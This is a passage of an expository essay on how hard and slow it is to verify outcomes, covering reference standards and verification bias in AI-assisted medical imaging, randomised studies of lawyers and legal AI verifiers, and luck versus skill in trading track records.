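| Tissue diagnosis | Whether the sampled tissue is diseased | A procedure, a pathologist's time and some risk to the patient | Days to weeks |
| Clinical follow-up | Whether disease comes to light later | Low per patient where good registries exist, but a study needs many patients | One to several years |
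| A second kind of scan | Whether a more sensitive image shows the same thing | Another scan and another reading | Hours to months |
| A panel of readers | Whether several experts see the finding | Several readings, and time to settle disagreements | Minutes per image, but often weeks to organise |
| One reader's report | Whether one expert saw the finding | Nothing extra if the report already exists | Hours to days |

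Even a tissue diagnosis can be wrong if the needle misses the tumour, and a biopsy is too invasive to use on everyone. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that between 59% and 65% of biopsies in a German screening study found cancer, so more than a third turned out to be unnecessary. A second scan is safer but can miss disease. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026), a review of AI for finding inflammation around the roots of teeth, cites a study of human cadavers. In that study, a three-dimensional dental scan detected 89% of the lesions that tissue samples confirmed, while a single ordinary X-ray detected 27%.

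Waiting lists account for much of the delay. LungIMPACT, a randomised trial in five British hospital groups, tested whether AI could speed up lung cancer diagnosis by moving abnormal chest X-rays to the front of the queue. The median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34, according to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. But patients with cancer waited a median of 44 days for a diagnosis with AI and 46 without, a difference that was not significant according to Patient Safety Learning's *AI found to not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. The median wait for a CT scan was 53 days in both groups, according to ReachMD's *AI Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung Cancer Pathway* (2026).

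### Illness that nobody confirms

Because doctors rarely biopsy patients whose scans look normal, verification bias can make radiologists seem more accurate than they are.

Suppose 100 people in a screening programme have cancer. A radiologist flags 80 of them, and biopsies confirm all 80. Of the 20 people the radiologist missed, only two get a diagnosis before the study ends. The records then show 82 cancers, so the radiologist's sensitivity (the share of ill people correctly flagged) appears to be 80/82, or 98%, when it is actually 80%.

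The same bias makes poor readers look almost as good as strong ones. If s is the true sensitivity and d is the share of missed cases that later come to light,

apparent sensitivity = s / (s + (1 − s) · d).

If d is 0.1, a radiologist who detects half of all cancers appears to detect 91% of them (0.5/0.55). The gap between the two radiologists appears to be 7 percentage points, when it is really 30.

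Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues faced this problem in *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* (2025), which tested software that looks for blood clots in the lungs on CT scans done for other reasons. The software flagged 93 of 5,042 patients. Two radiologists reviewed all 93 scans but only 107 of the roughly 4,900 others, and a third settled their disagreements. They confirmed 81 of the flagged cases and found 3 missed clots among the 106 unflagged scans they could use. The reported sensitivity is 81/84, or 96.4%, even for the full group, because the researchers assumed that no unreviewed scan showed a clot.

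If the software missed clots at the same rate in the unreviewed scans, it missed about 140 altogether, and its sensitivity was about 37%. That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Three cases are few to extrapolate from, and the calculation implies that 4.4% of patients had a clot, more than in any of the earlier studies that Ambrogio and colleagues cite. If the true share was 2.6%, as in a meta-analysis they mention, the sensitivity would be about 62%. Reviewing more of the unflagged scans would have narrowed the range, but the hospital was short of radiologists and had no funding for the work.

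### How long to wait for missed cancers

Longer follow-up uncovers more of the missed cases, and this can change whether AI or radiologists appear more accurate. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, compared three AI systems with the original readings of Swedish mammograms, known as the VAIB study. They counted a woman as having cancer if doctors diagnosed it within a set period after the scan, and they varied that period:

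| Follow-up after the scan | Radiologists' apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 93% |
| 24 months | 73% |
| 36 months | 54% |
| 48 months | 33% |

The radiologists performed about as well as the AI systems when follow-up lasted three years, but consistently better when it was shorter. Much of this advantage arises because the radiologists' own decisions affect when cancers are found. When a radiologist flags a mammogram, the woman soon has further tests, so the cancer is recorded within weeks. If the AI would have flagged it but the radiologist does not, the cancer may not be found for two or three years. A study that ends after 12 months counts that woman as healthy and the AI's correct warning as a false alarm. Schurz and colleagues conclude that three years is the shortest follow-up that avoids favouring radiologists.

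Longer follow-up has its own disadvantage, because a cancer diagnosed after four years may not have existed at the time of the scan. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) re-examined 119 Swiss mammograms from women who later developed an interval cancer, one that appears between a clear result and the next screening. Radiologists who knew about the cancers could see signs of them in only 37 (31%). Counting the other 82 as mistakes by the original readers would be unfair.

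AI may detect warning signs that people can't see. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, an AI system gave its highest risk score to about 45% of the mammograms that preceded interval cancers. A high score isn't a diagnosis, and some of those women may only have been at greater risk. Researchers could discover the pattern only because they knew which women later developed cancer. If they had treated the original readers' verdicts as correct, all those high scores would have counted as errors.

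### Disagreement among readers

A panel avoids the long wait, but its verdict depends on how the members combine their opinions. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and Shetty (2021) had six radiologists examine 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings, including fractures, an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs. The radiologists first worked alone, then split into two panels of three so the researchers could see whether separate panels reached the same verdict. Each panel discussed its disagreements online.

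Majority voting improved agreement on all six findings. Discussion settled most disagreements within two rounds and further improved agreement on fractures, enlarged hearts and collapsed lungs. Duggan and colleagues recommend different methods for different findings, including counting a finding as present if any reader reports it. A developer who uses panels therefore needs experts to choose the method as well as to read the scans.

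Di Grezia, Nazzaro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cancer Detection*, measured disagreement among five breast radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience. The radiologists independently examined mammograms from 213 women who had received a contrast dye, and rated breast density and how strongly the normal tissue took up the dye, using four categories for each. Fleiss' kappa was 0.68 for density and 0.54 for dye uptake. These ratings matter because dense tissue can hide tumours and may lead doctors to order more scans.

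The radiologists then resolved their disagreements, and their consensus was used as the ground truth for training and testing an AI system. When they used the system, their agreement rose to a kappa of 0.82. They became more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, since people who see the same suggestion may all follow it.

### When the panel is wrong

Huh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance*, tested panels against a stronger standard. They collected chest X-rays from 50 patients with lung cancer that pathologists had confirmed and 50 people with normal CT scans. Ten chest radiologists read the X-rays without knowing the diagnoses, and the researchers used their readings to build five reference standards:

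| Reference standard | Share of confirmed cancers detected |
|---|---|
| Statistical model of all ten readers | 72.6% |
| Most experienced reader alone | 70.2% |
| Majority vote of seven | 68.8% |
| Consensus of two | 62.2% |
| Consensus of three | 60.4% |

The statistical model estimated each reader's reliability from the patterns of agreement. Majority votes by panels of three readers detected 65.3% of the cancers, and panels of nine detected only 68.0%, because the readers tended to miss the same ones. Some of those were probably impossible to see, since 8 of the 50 tumours were not visible on the X-rays.

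Another ten radiologists then read the same X-rays, with and without AI. Without AI, their sensitivity was 66.4% against the confirmed diagnoses but 83.8% against the panel's majority vote. The panel had missed many of the same cancers, so these did not count as misses under the majority vote. AI raised the radiologists' sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points against the confirmed diagnoses but by only 2.8 points against the majority vote, so relying on the panel would have hidden more than half of the benefit.

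A simple example shows why a model scored only against a panel cannot be shown to surpass it. Suppose a panel detects 70 of 100 cancers and correctly clears 100 healthy people. One model copies the panel exactly. Another detects the same 70 cancers and 20 more, also without any false alarms. Specificity in the table is the share of supposedly healthy people whom the model clears:

| Model | True sensitivity | Sensitivity against panel | Specificity against panel |
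|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the panel | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Detects 20 more cancers | 90% | 100% | 85% |

The better model gets the worse score because the panel labelled those 20 patients healthy. Training on the panel's labels would penalize the model for detecting disease in them. A model trained on experts' labels may still outperform those experts by being more consistent, as Goldberg's models of clinicians did, but researchers need an independent reference standard to prove it.

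Many accuracy studies lack an independent reference. Alkhattab and Bokhary found 44 studies of AI for detecting inflammation around tooth roots. In 34 (77%), the researchers either used a person's reading of the same image as the reference or did not describe the reference clearly enough to identify it. Only eight used an independent reference. The review also cites an earlier one in which all 47 studies relied on human interpretation. One commercial product detected 92.3% of lesions when measured against readings of the same images, but 47.9% when measured against three-dimensional scans that other readers had interpreted independently.

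These counts come from dentistry, where ordinary X-rays miss a lot of disease, so they may not apply to all of radiology. But the problem also occurs outside dentistry. Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, criticise a study of animal X-rays in which the AI's answers contributed to the consensus used to define the correct answers.

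### Random assignment in breast screening

Researchers can compare two ways of reading scans without knowing about every missed cancer. If they assign patients at random, the two groups should start with similar numbers of cancers, and later diagnoses will show which method missed more. The Swedish MASAI trial did this with mammography.

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. MASAI assigned 105,934 women either to this procedure or to screening with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The final results appear in Gommers and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and NDTV's *AI-Supported Mammography More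 Effective Than Standard Screenings For Breast Cancer* gives the number of cancers in each group:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 338/420 = 80.5% | 262/355 = 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The trial met that standard, but it does not show that AI made interval cancers rarer.

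About two-thirds of the rise in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, the same number as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 338/431, or 78.4%. The next screening might have found some of the additional cancers anyway, and others might never have harmed the patient. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers a real benefit more likely than overdiagnosis because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive but had not spread to the lymph nodes.

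The trial took about five years from enrolling the first women to publishing the final results, which use interval cancers as a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer. Kristina Lång, the trial's lead researcher, explained in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* that such deaths take too long to evaluate. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with mostly experienced radiologists. It tested AI as an aid to radiologists, so it can't show how well AI would do alone.

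Results from Germany suggest that the higher detection rate is not unique to Sweden. In PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. But PRAIM did not assign women at random, so differences between the groups could explain part of the gap.

In ScreenTrustMRI, a later Swedish trial, AI identified 1,315 women as having a high risk of cancer although radiologists had read their mammograms as normal. The researchers randomly offered some of them an MRI, which is more sensitive than a mammogram. They then counted interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 millimetres and cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that over 27 months these affected 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI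 and 26.1 per 1,000 without, or about 3 women compared with 17 if the groups were equal in size. The trial supports giving these women an MRI, but it had no group chosen without AI, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the AI's selection.

England began a much larger trial in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). That is only about £14 per woman, but the whole trial would cost too much and take too long to repeat for every update to an AI system.

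### Where training labels come from

Developers get some of their labels from pathology results and cancer registries. These are the best evidence that a patient had cancer, but they don't show a model where the tumour appears on the scan. Expertise is therefore still useful after a laboratory has settled the diagnosis. Huh and colleagues, for example, needed two radiologists to mark each confirmed tumour on the X-rays, using CT scans as a guide.

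Existing reports supply labels much more cheaply. CheXpert, a dataset that Stanford researchers released in 2019, contains 224,316 chest X-rays with labels that a program extracted from radiologists' reports. This reuses work that hospitals have already paid for, but the labels omit whatever the radiologists missed, and the program can misread their wording. Developers can instead pay radiologists to label scans for training, as Di Grezia and colleagues did with their panel, but this is hard to do on a large scale. Developers used more than 200,000 examinations to train and test the AI in MASAI, whereas the hospital in Ambrogio's study could spare radiologists for only 200.

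Many findings are never independently confirmed. In the study by Di Grezia and colleagues, pathologists examined tissue only from suspicious lesions, so the ratings of density and dye uptake relied entirely on the radiologists' opinions. Doctors also seldom investigate a slightly enlarged heart or a faint shadow that looks like an old scar if the patient feels well. Scans that a radiologist called normal are the largest unconfirmed group.

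A model trained on good labels still has to be checked in each hospital. Schurz and colleagues set the threshold at which an AI system flags a mammogram using images from one manufacturer's machines, then applied that threshold to images from another manufacturer's machines. Depending on the system and the direction of the switch, the number of cancers detected fell by as much as 32% or rose by as much as 33%. In the worst case, false alarms increased more than fivefold. A hospital therefore needs scans with known outcomes from its own machines, and radiologists to examine the errors, before it can rely on the system.

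### Ratings for cancer and for findings without a biopsy

| Work | Cost | Delay | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting cancer | High for a biopsy, low per patient for follow-up through registries | Weeks for cancers that a reader flags, two to three years or more for those a reader misses | Low for the tissue diagnosis, moderate for whether a reader should have seen a missed cancer |
| Findings without a biopsy | Moderate, because several radiologists have to read each scan | Days to weeks for a panel's verdict, and often no later confirmation | Moderate to high, depending on the finding |

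## Court records and randomly assigned lawyers

A court gives an official verdict in every case it tries, but the verdict doesn't show whether another lawyer would have done better. Most disputes also end without a verdict. In US federal courts, roughly 1% of civil cases have reached trial in recent years, typically about three years after filing.

### Why tried cases are unusual

In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why cases that reach trial differ from those that settle. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) sets out the Priest-Klein model step by step. The model places every dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. After a road accident, the line might measure how carelessly the defendant drove. The plaintiff wins if the case lies beyond the standard;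 otherwise the defendant wins.

Both sides know the standard, but each estimates the position of the case with some error. Each then works out the chance that the plaintiff will win. If the plaintiff puts it at Pp and the defendant at Pd, they go to trial when

Pp − Pd > (C − S) / J,

where J is the damages at stake, C is what a trial would cost the two sides together, and S is what settling would cost them. When the gap is smaller, some payment exists that both would prefer to a trial, and the model assumes that they agree on one.

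Suppose $1 million is at stake, and each side would spend $125,000 on a trial or $25,000 on settling. They will go to trial if the plaintiff puts its chance of winning more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant does. In a close case, the plaintiff's estimate might lie exactly on the standard, which implies a 50% chance that the plaintiff wins. If the defendant's estimate is one standard deviation lower, it implies a 16% chance. The plaintiff will accept no less than $400,000 and the defendant will pay no more than $260,000, so they go to trial.

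In a strong case, the two estimates can be just as far apart on the line and still imply almost the same chance that the plaintiff wins. If the defendant's estimate is two standard deviations beyond the standard and the plaintiff's is three, those chances are 97.7% and 99.9%. The plaintiff would accept about $900,000 and the defendant would pay up to $1.08 million, so they settle.

Trials therefore consist mainly of close cases. As both sides estimate more accurately, the cases that reach trial lie closer to the standard, with about half on each side of it. In the limit, plaintiffs win 50% of trials, however strong the typical claim is, provided both sides have the same amount at stake. A doctor accused of malpractice may have more at stake because she could also lose her reputation, and the model then predicts that plaintiffs will win fewer than half.

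Good evidence shows that tried cases are unrepresentative, but they don't always differ from settled cases in the same way. Klerman and Lee describe a study by David Studdert and Michelle Mello in which experts reviewed the files of malpractice claims. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. The pattern was reversed in 13th-century private prosecutions. For a time, judges took jury verdicts even in cases that had settled, and juries found 82% of defendants guilty in litigated cases but only 37% in settled ones. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) found almost no difference in average recovery between settled and litigated cases from 2004 to 2013.

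### What a win rate can still show

Klerman and Lee put the settlement rate at around two-thirds in the US and often at 20% or less in other countries. Priest and Klein had inferred that 99% of American cases settled, because only about 1% went to trial, and so thought that American courts were close to the limit. But judges dismiss or decide many cases without a trial. The lower settlement rate implies that the sides' estimates are fairly inaccurate, so the pull towards 50% is weaker than Priest and Klein believed.

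Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, argue that win rates can still reveal something about the law. In one test, Peter Siegelman and John Donohue expected people to bring weaker employment discrimination claims during recessions, when it is harder to find another job. If selection were complete, the plaintiffs' win rate at trial would have stayed the same, but it fell. Gelbach (2016) considers Klerman and Lee too optimistic, and shows that a generalised version of Priest and Klein's model can produce any win rate.

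Even on the optimistic view, win rates are much more useful for comparing large groups of similar cases than for comparing two lawyers. Suppose two plaintiffs' lawyers have each handled 100 cases, tried 20 of them and won 10. Their other 80 cases were strong and would have been worth an average of $200,000 each at trial. One lawyer settled hers for an average of $180,000, and the other settled his for an average of $100,000. Her clients received $6.4 million more than his from these settlements, but both lawyers have a win rate of 50%.

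If she had tried the 80 strong cases and won 90% of them, her win rate would have risen to 82%. But she would have served her clients worse, because they would have paid for 80 more trials and waited years for the money. An outsider usually can't correct for this because settlements are often confidential. Even someone who knew every settlement amount would need an expert to estimate what the cases were worth.

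### Lawyers assigned at random

Lawyers can be compared fairly only if they receive similar cases. They usually don't, because clients with strong cases and money look for lawyers with good reputations, and those lawyers can choose their clients. Some public defence systems avoid this selection by assigning lawyers by rotation or at random.

Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make*, studied murder cases in Philadelphia from 1994 to 2005. A court clerk kept a log of defendants who could not afford a lawyer, and assigned every fifth one to the public defender's office. Judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. Many defendants later changed lawyers, often because the public defender had a conflict of interest, so Anderson and Heaton compared the groups as the clerk had first assigned them:

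| | Assigned a private lawyer | Assigned a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 2,677 | 480 |
| Had a public defender at formal arraignment | 15.5% | 59.2% |
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 79.2% |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% |
| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 38.4% |

The original assignment changed who represented only about 44% of the defendants (59.2% − 15.5%). The gap of 6.7 percentage points in life sentences must come from those defendants, so actually having a public defender reduced their chance of a life sentence by about 15 points (6.7 / 0.44). After adjusting for the defendants' records, charges and other characteristics, Anderson and Heaton estimated a reduction of 16 points, or 62%. They also estimated that public defenders reduced expected prison time by 2.6 years, or 24%.

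The effect on murder convictions is much less certain. The unadjusted estimate is a reduction of 5 points, which could easily be due to chance. The adjusted estimate is 11 points (19%), but it is no longer statistically significant once Anderson and Heaton correct for having tested many outcomes.

Counting wins and losses would have missed most of the benefit, since almost the same share of each group was convicted of something. Public defenders seem to have helped largely by persuading clients to plead guilty to lesser charges. A conventional analysis, which compared defendants by the lawyer they ended up with, also understated the effect, putting the reduction in life sentences at only 5 points.

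The study compares two ways of organising a defence, not the talent of individual lawyers. Public defenders worked in salaried teams with their own investigators. Appointed lawyers got a flat fee for preparation, which was $2,000 if the case went to trial, so they had little financial reason to prepare well. Anderson worked in a different unit of the public defender's organisation until 2004, but the random assignment limits how much this could have influenced the results. Shem-Tov's *Make or Buy* compared defendants within the same case in San Francisco and found a smaller advantage for public defenders, who reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22%.

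*The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) examined differences between individual lawyers using 11,866 felony cases that the public defender's office in Las Vegas had assigned at random among 76 lawyers. Clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile of ability were 14 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than clients of a lawyer at the 10th. But the lawyers averaged only about 156 cases each. If half of all clients were normally locked up, luck alone would produce a gap of about 10 points between those percentiles in the raw records of equally good lawyers.

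Abrams and Yoon's result on experience is less affected by luck because it pools many lawyers. Lawyers with ten years in the office reduced their clients' average time behind bars by 17% compared with lawyers in their first year. The law school they had attended made no significant difference.

In Travis County, Texas, by contrast, less experienced lawyers tended to do better. *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh, 2026) covers 180 private lawyers whom the county appointed from a rotating list in misdemeanour cases. Replacing a lawyer at the 10th percentile with one at the 90th raised the chance of a dismissal by 6 percentage points. The better lawyers also tended to come from lower-ranked law schools. Both patterns may arise because successful private lawyers stop taking appointed cases, while a public defender's office keeps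 some of its best people. An AI developer recruiting lawyers therefore can't assume that senior ones, or those from higher-ranked law schools, get the best results.

### Random offers of legal help

Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, randomised offers of help from a Harvard student clinic that represented people in disputes over unemployment benefits. The offers had no statistically significant effect on claimants' chance of winning, but they delayed the proceedings by about two weeks on average. The blog post *Iatrogenic Legal Assistance* (2011) interpreted an early draft as evidence that the offers had hurt claimants.

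The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. J-PAL's *Legal Assistance for Unemployment Benefit Claims in the United States* reports a sample of 207 cases. If the groups were equal in size and three-quarters of claimants would have won without an offer, the trial could reliably detect only an improvement of about 17 percentage points or more. It also measured the effect of offering a lawyer, which is smaller than the effect of having one if some people decline the offer and others find help elsewhere.

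The results of legal help also vary between courts. In *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs* (2012), Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy randomly offered tenants facing eviction in a Massachusetts housing court either a lawyer for the whole case or a referral to a lawyer for the day. They found no statistically significant advantage from the offer of a lawyer for the whole case. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013), by the same researchers, reports a similar trial in a district court in the same state. About two-thirds of tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those with limited help.

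Random assignment is rare in commercial litigation. A legal aid office with too few lawyers has to turn some people away anyway, so it can choose its clients by lottery, but a company with $50 million at stake will not let a researcher choose its lawyers that way. Abrams and Yoon add that several lawyers often work on one civil case, so it is hard to tell what each contributed, and that outsiders seldom see the result unless there is a trial. Commercial disputes also differ so much in size and subject that even a willing law firm might have too few comparable cases.

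### How well lawyers predict their own cases

Anyone can check a lawyer's prediction once the case ends. For *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues asked 481 American lawyers for the minimum result they wanted in a case due for trial, and how likely they were to achieve it. Those who were 86% to 100% confident succeeded only 70% of the time, according to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*.

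Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2025) notes that experience did not measurably improve the forecasts. Asking lawyers to list reasons why they might fail did not help either. The lack of improvement with experience fits the conditions Kahneman and Klein set for learning from it, since litigators get few results and wait a long time for them. Taking a side may also distort forecasts, and Spamann (2024) cites the same study as evidence that lawyers' predictions lean towards their own client. But the lawyers may have taken cases they already found convincing, so the study alone can't establish that taking a side caused the bias.

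*Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) compared verdicts in 2,054 California cases with the last settlement offers each side had rejected. About 61% of plaintiffs won no more at trial than they had been offered, and they were worse off by an average of about $43,000. Defendants had to pay more than the plaintiff had offered to accept in only 24% of cases, but the difference averaged $1.1 million.

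Rejecting such an offer may still have been sensible. If a plaintiff turns down $100,000 for a 40% chance of $500,000, she will end up worse off 60% of the time, although the gamble is worth $200,000 on average before costs. Kiser and colleagues also examined only cases in which negotiations had failed, so their figures don't measure how well lawyers judge offers in general. To use rejected offers as a training signal, a developer would need many similar cases and information about what each side knew at the time.

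### Verifiers for legal AI

Developers can avoid the delay by using old judgments. They can hide the result of a finished case, have a model predict it, and have a program compare the two in seconds. The result cost the court and the parties a great deal, but the developer gets it almost for free. Selective labels are a problem here too, because cases that settled produce no judgments to train the model on. Judges also write their summaries of the facts after deciding, so a summary may contain hints about the outcome that no lawyer had beforehand. And each record shows only what happened under the strategy the lawyers used, not what would have happened under another.

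Exam questions are even easier to score because they come with an answer key. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) trained a small model on about 17,000 worked legal answers, then used reinforcement learning, and tested the model on multiple-choice questions. Answering such questions correctly shows that a model can apply a rule to facts someone else has selected. A litigator also has to decide which facts to look for and which witnesses to call.

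A program can check whether a cited case exists, but someone has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested leading commercial legal research tools in 2024 and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

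Developers use rubrics to grade open-ended legal advice. Scale AI's *PRBench* (2025) contains 1,100 tasks in law and finance, with 19,356 grading criteria that professionals wrote, about 18 per task. The best model at the time scored 0.37 out of 1 on the hardest legal tasks. The score depends on what experienced lawyers think good advice should contain, and no court tests the advice.

For litigation strategy, lawyers can offer demonstrations and criticism, though neither their confidence nor their win rates show whose advice a model should copy.

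### Ratings for litigation strategy and narrower legal tasks

| Work | Cost | Delay | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litigation strategy | Very high, because a fair comparison needs many similar cases and random assignment | Months to years | High, because nobody sees the result of the strategy not chosen |
| Valuing a settlement | High, because an expert has to estimate what a court would have awarded | Often no later confirmation | High |
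| Predicting a verdict | Very low once the court has ruled | Months to years for new cases, seconds for old ones | Low |
| Writing a legal memo | Moderate, because lawyers have to write a rubric or review the memo | Minutes to days | Moderate |
| Checking that a cited case exists | Very low | Seconds | Low |
| Checking that a cited case supports the argument | Moderate, because a lawyer has to read it | Minutes to hours | Low to moderate |

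## Track records and backtests in trading and business

A trader's results cost less to verify, arrive sooner and are disputed less than a litigator's, but they depend so much on luck that a short record is weak evidence of skill. Someone with no skill can also produce an impressive record by testing many strategies on past prices and picking the best.

### How long a track record has to be

Investors often judge a trader by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average excess return over a safe asset, such as a short-term government bond, divided by the standard deviation of the excess returns. A fund that beats the safe asset by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

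Over y years, luck gives the average return μ a standard error of σ/√y, where σ is the standard deviation. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the t-statistic:

t = μ / (σ/√y) = S·√y

Here S is the Sharpe ratio. Researchers usually want a t-statistic of about 2 before they rule out luck, so the number of years needed is

y = (2/S)²

| Sharpe ratio | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 |
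| 0.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 |

These figures are optimistic because a trader with a true ratio of S has only about an even chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2 in that time. A trader with a ratio of 0.5 would need about 31 years to have an 80% chance, the standard applied earlier to trial lawyers.

Measuring an investment's returns more often hardly improves the estimate of its Sharpe ratio. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) gives the variance of an estimated annual Sharpe ratio as approximately (1 + S²/2q)/y, where S is the true annual ratio, q is the number of returns per year and y is the number of years. For a ratio of 0.5, switching from monthly to daily returns reduces this variance by only 1%.

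Making more independent bets helps much more. Suppose a high-frequency trading firm, whose computers may hold shares for less than a second, makes an average profit on each trade equal to 1% of the trade's standard deviation. The firm would need (2/0.01)² = 40,000 independent trades to reach a t-statistic of 2, which takes four days at 10,000 trades a day. An investor with the same ratio of average profit to standard deviation who makes 20 independent decisions a year would need 2,000 years.

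The calculation also assumes that returns follow a bell curve, and Bailey and colleagues warn that the Sharpe ratio can mislead when they don't. Suppose a strategy has a 99% chance of gaining $1 each month and a 1% chance of losing $99. It makes nothing on average, but it has about a 70% chance of going three years without a loss (0.99³⁶).

### Luck and skill among mutual funds

A fund can also make money because the whole market rose. Researchers therefore measure alpha, the return beyond that of a comparable passive portfolio, which holds a broad set of shares without trying to pick winners. Fama and French (2010) estimated alpha for 3,156 actively managed US funds between 1984 and 2006 in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*.

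To find out how much of the variation could be luck, they subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns. This gave them an artificial set of funds that rose and fell like the real ones but had no skill. They drew 273 months at random, allowing repeats, and estimated every fund's alpha again. They repeated the procedure 10,000 times, using the same months for every fund within each draw to preserve the funds' tendency to move together. The table compares the t-statistics for the real and artificial funds:

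| Position among funds | Artificial funds, no skill | Real funds, before expenses | Real funds, after expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.19 | −2.84 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.62 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 2.04 | 1.54 |

Before expenses, the best real funds did better than expected from luck alone and the worst did worse, so managers seem to differ in skill. After expenses, even the fund at the 95th percentile looked slightly worse than its artificial counterpart. Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance* reports that Fama and French expect low-cost index funds, which track a market, to perform about as well as the top 3% of active funds.

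Fama and French estimated that true alpha before expenses has a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year. About 16% of managers would then beat their benchmarks by more than 1.25 points. If luck moves such a fund's result by 5 points in a typical year, its ratio of alpha to luck is 0.25, and it would need 64 years of returns to reach a t-statistic of 2. The researchers could detect differences in skill because they had thousands of funds. The economist Cochrane explains in his teaching notes that when average returns vary across funds by more than luck allows, this is evidence of some skill, but an investor still can't tell which funds have it.

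Researchers disagree about how to test statistically for skill in fund returns. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, argue that Fama and French's simulations can miss funds with large alphas because of an undersampling problem. They also find that an earlier method by Kosowski and colleagues often detects skill when no fund has any.

A simpler test for investors is whether last year's winners keep winning. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues found that of the 334 large-company funds in the top half of their group in 2021, only 4.5% stayed there in each of the next four years, to the end of 2025. By chance, 6.25% would be expected to stay. The shortfall is about six funds, which could easily be luck. None of the 164 funds in the top quarter stayed there throughout, but fewer than one would be expected to by chance.

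The results look quite different over three years. Of the funds in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there through 2025, compared with the 25% expected by chance. This could reflect skill, but funds that own similar shares also tend to do well or badly at the same time. Among large-company funds in the bottom quarter for 2020–2022, 49% were in the top quarter for 2023–2025. That reversal is more likely to reflect a change in which shares were in favour than a sudden gain in ability.

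Persistence also varies by market. In S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Europe Persistence Scorecard*, 16% of equity funds in the top half in 2021 stayed there for five years, more than twice the share expected by chance. S&P Dow Jones Indices publishes both scorecards and earns money from indices that compete with active managers, so it has an interest in showing that active managers do badly.

### How competition can hide skill

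Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, argue that investors remove the evidence of skill from returns by giving more money to managers who have done well. A larger fund is harder to run profitably, because the manager runs out of good ideas and the fund's large trades move prices against it. Investors keep adding money until the fund's expected return, after costs and fees, is no better than that of a passive portfolio.

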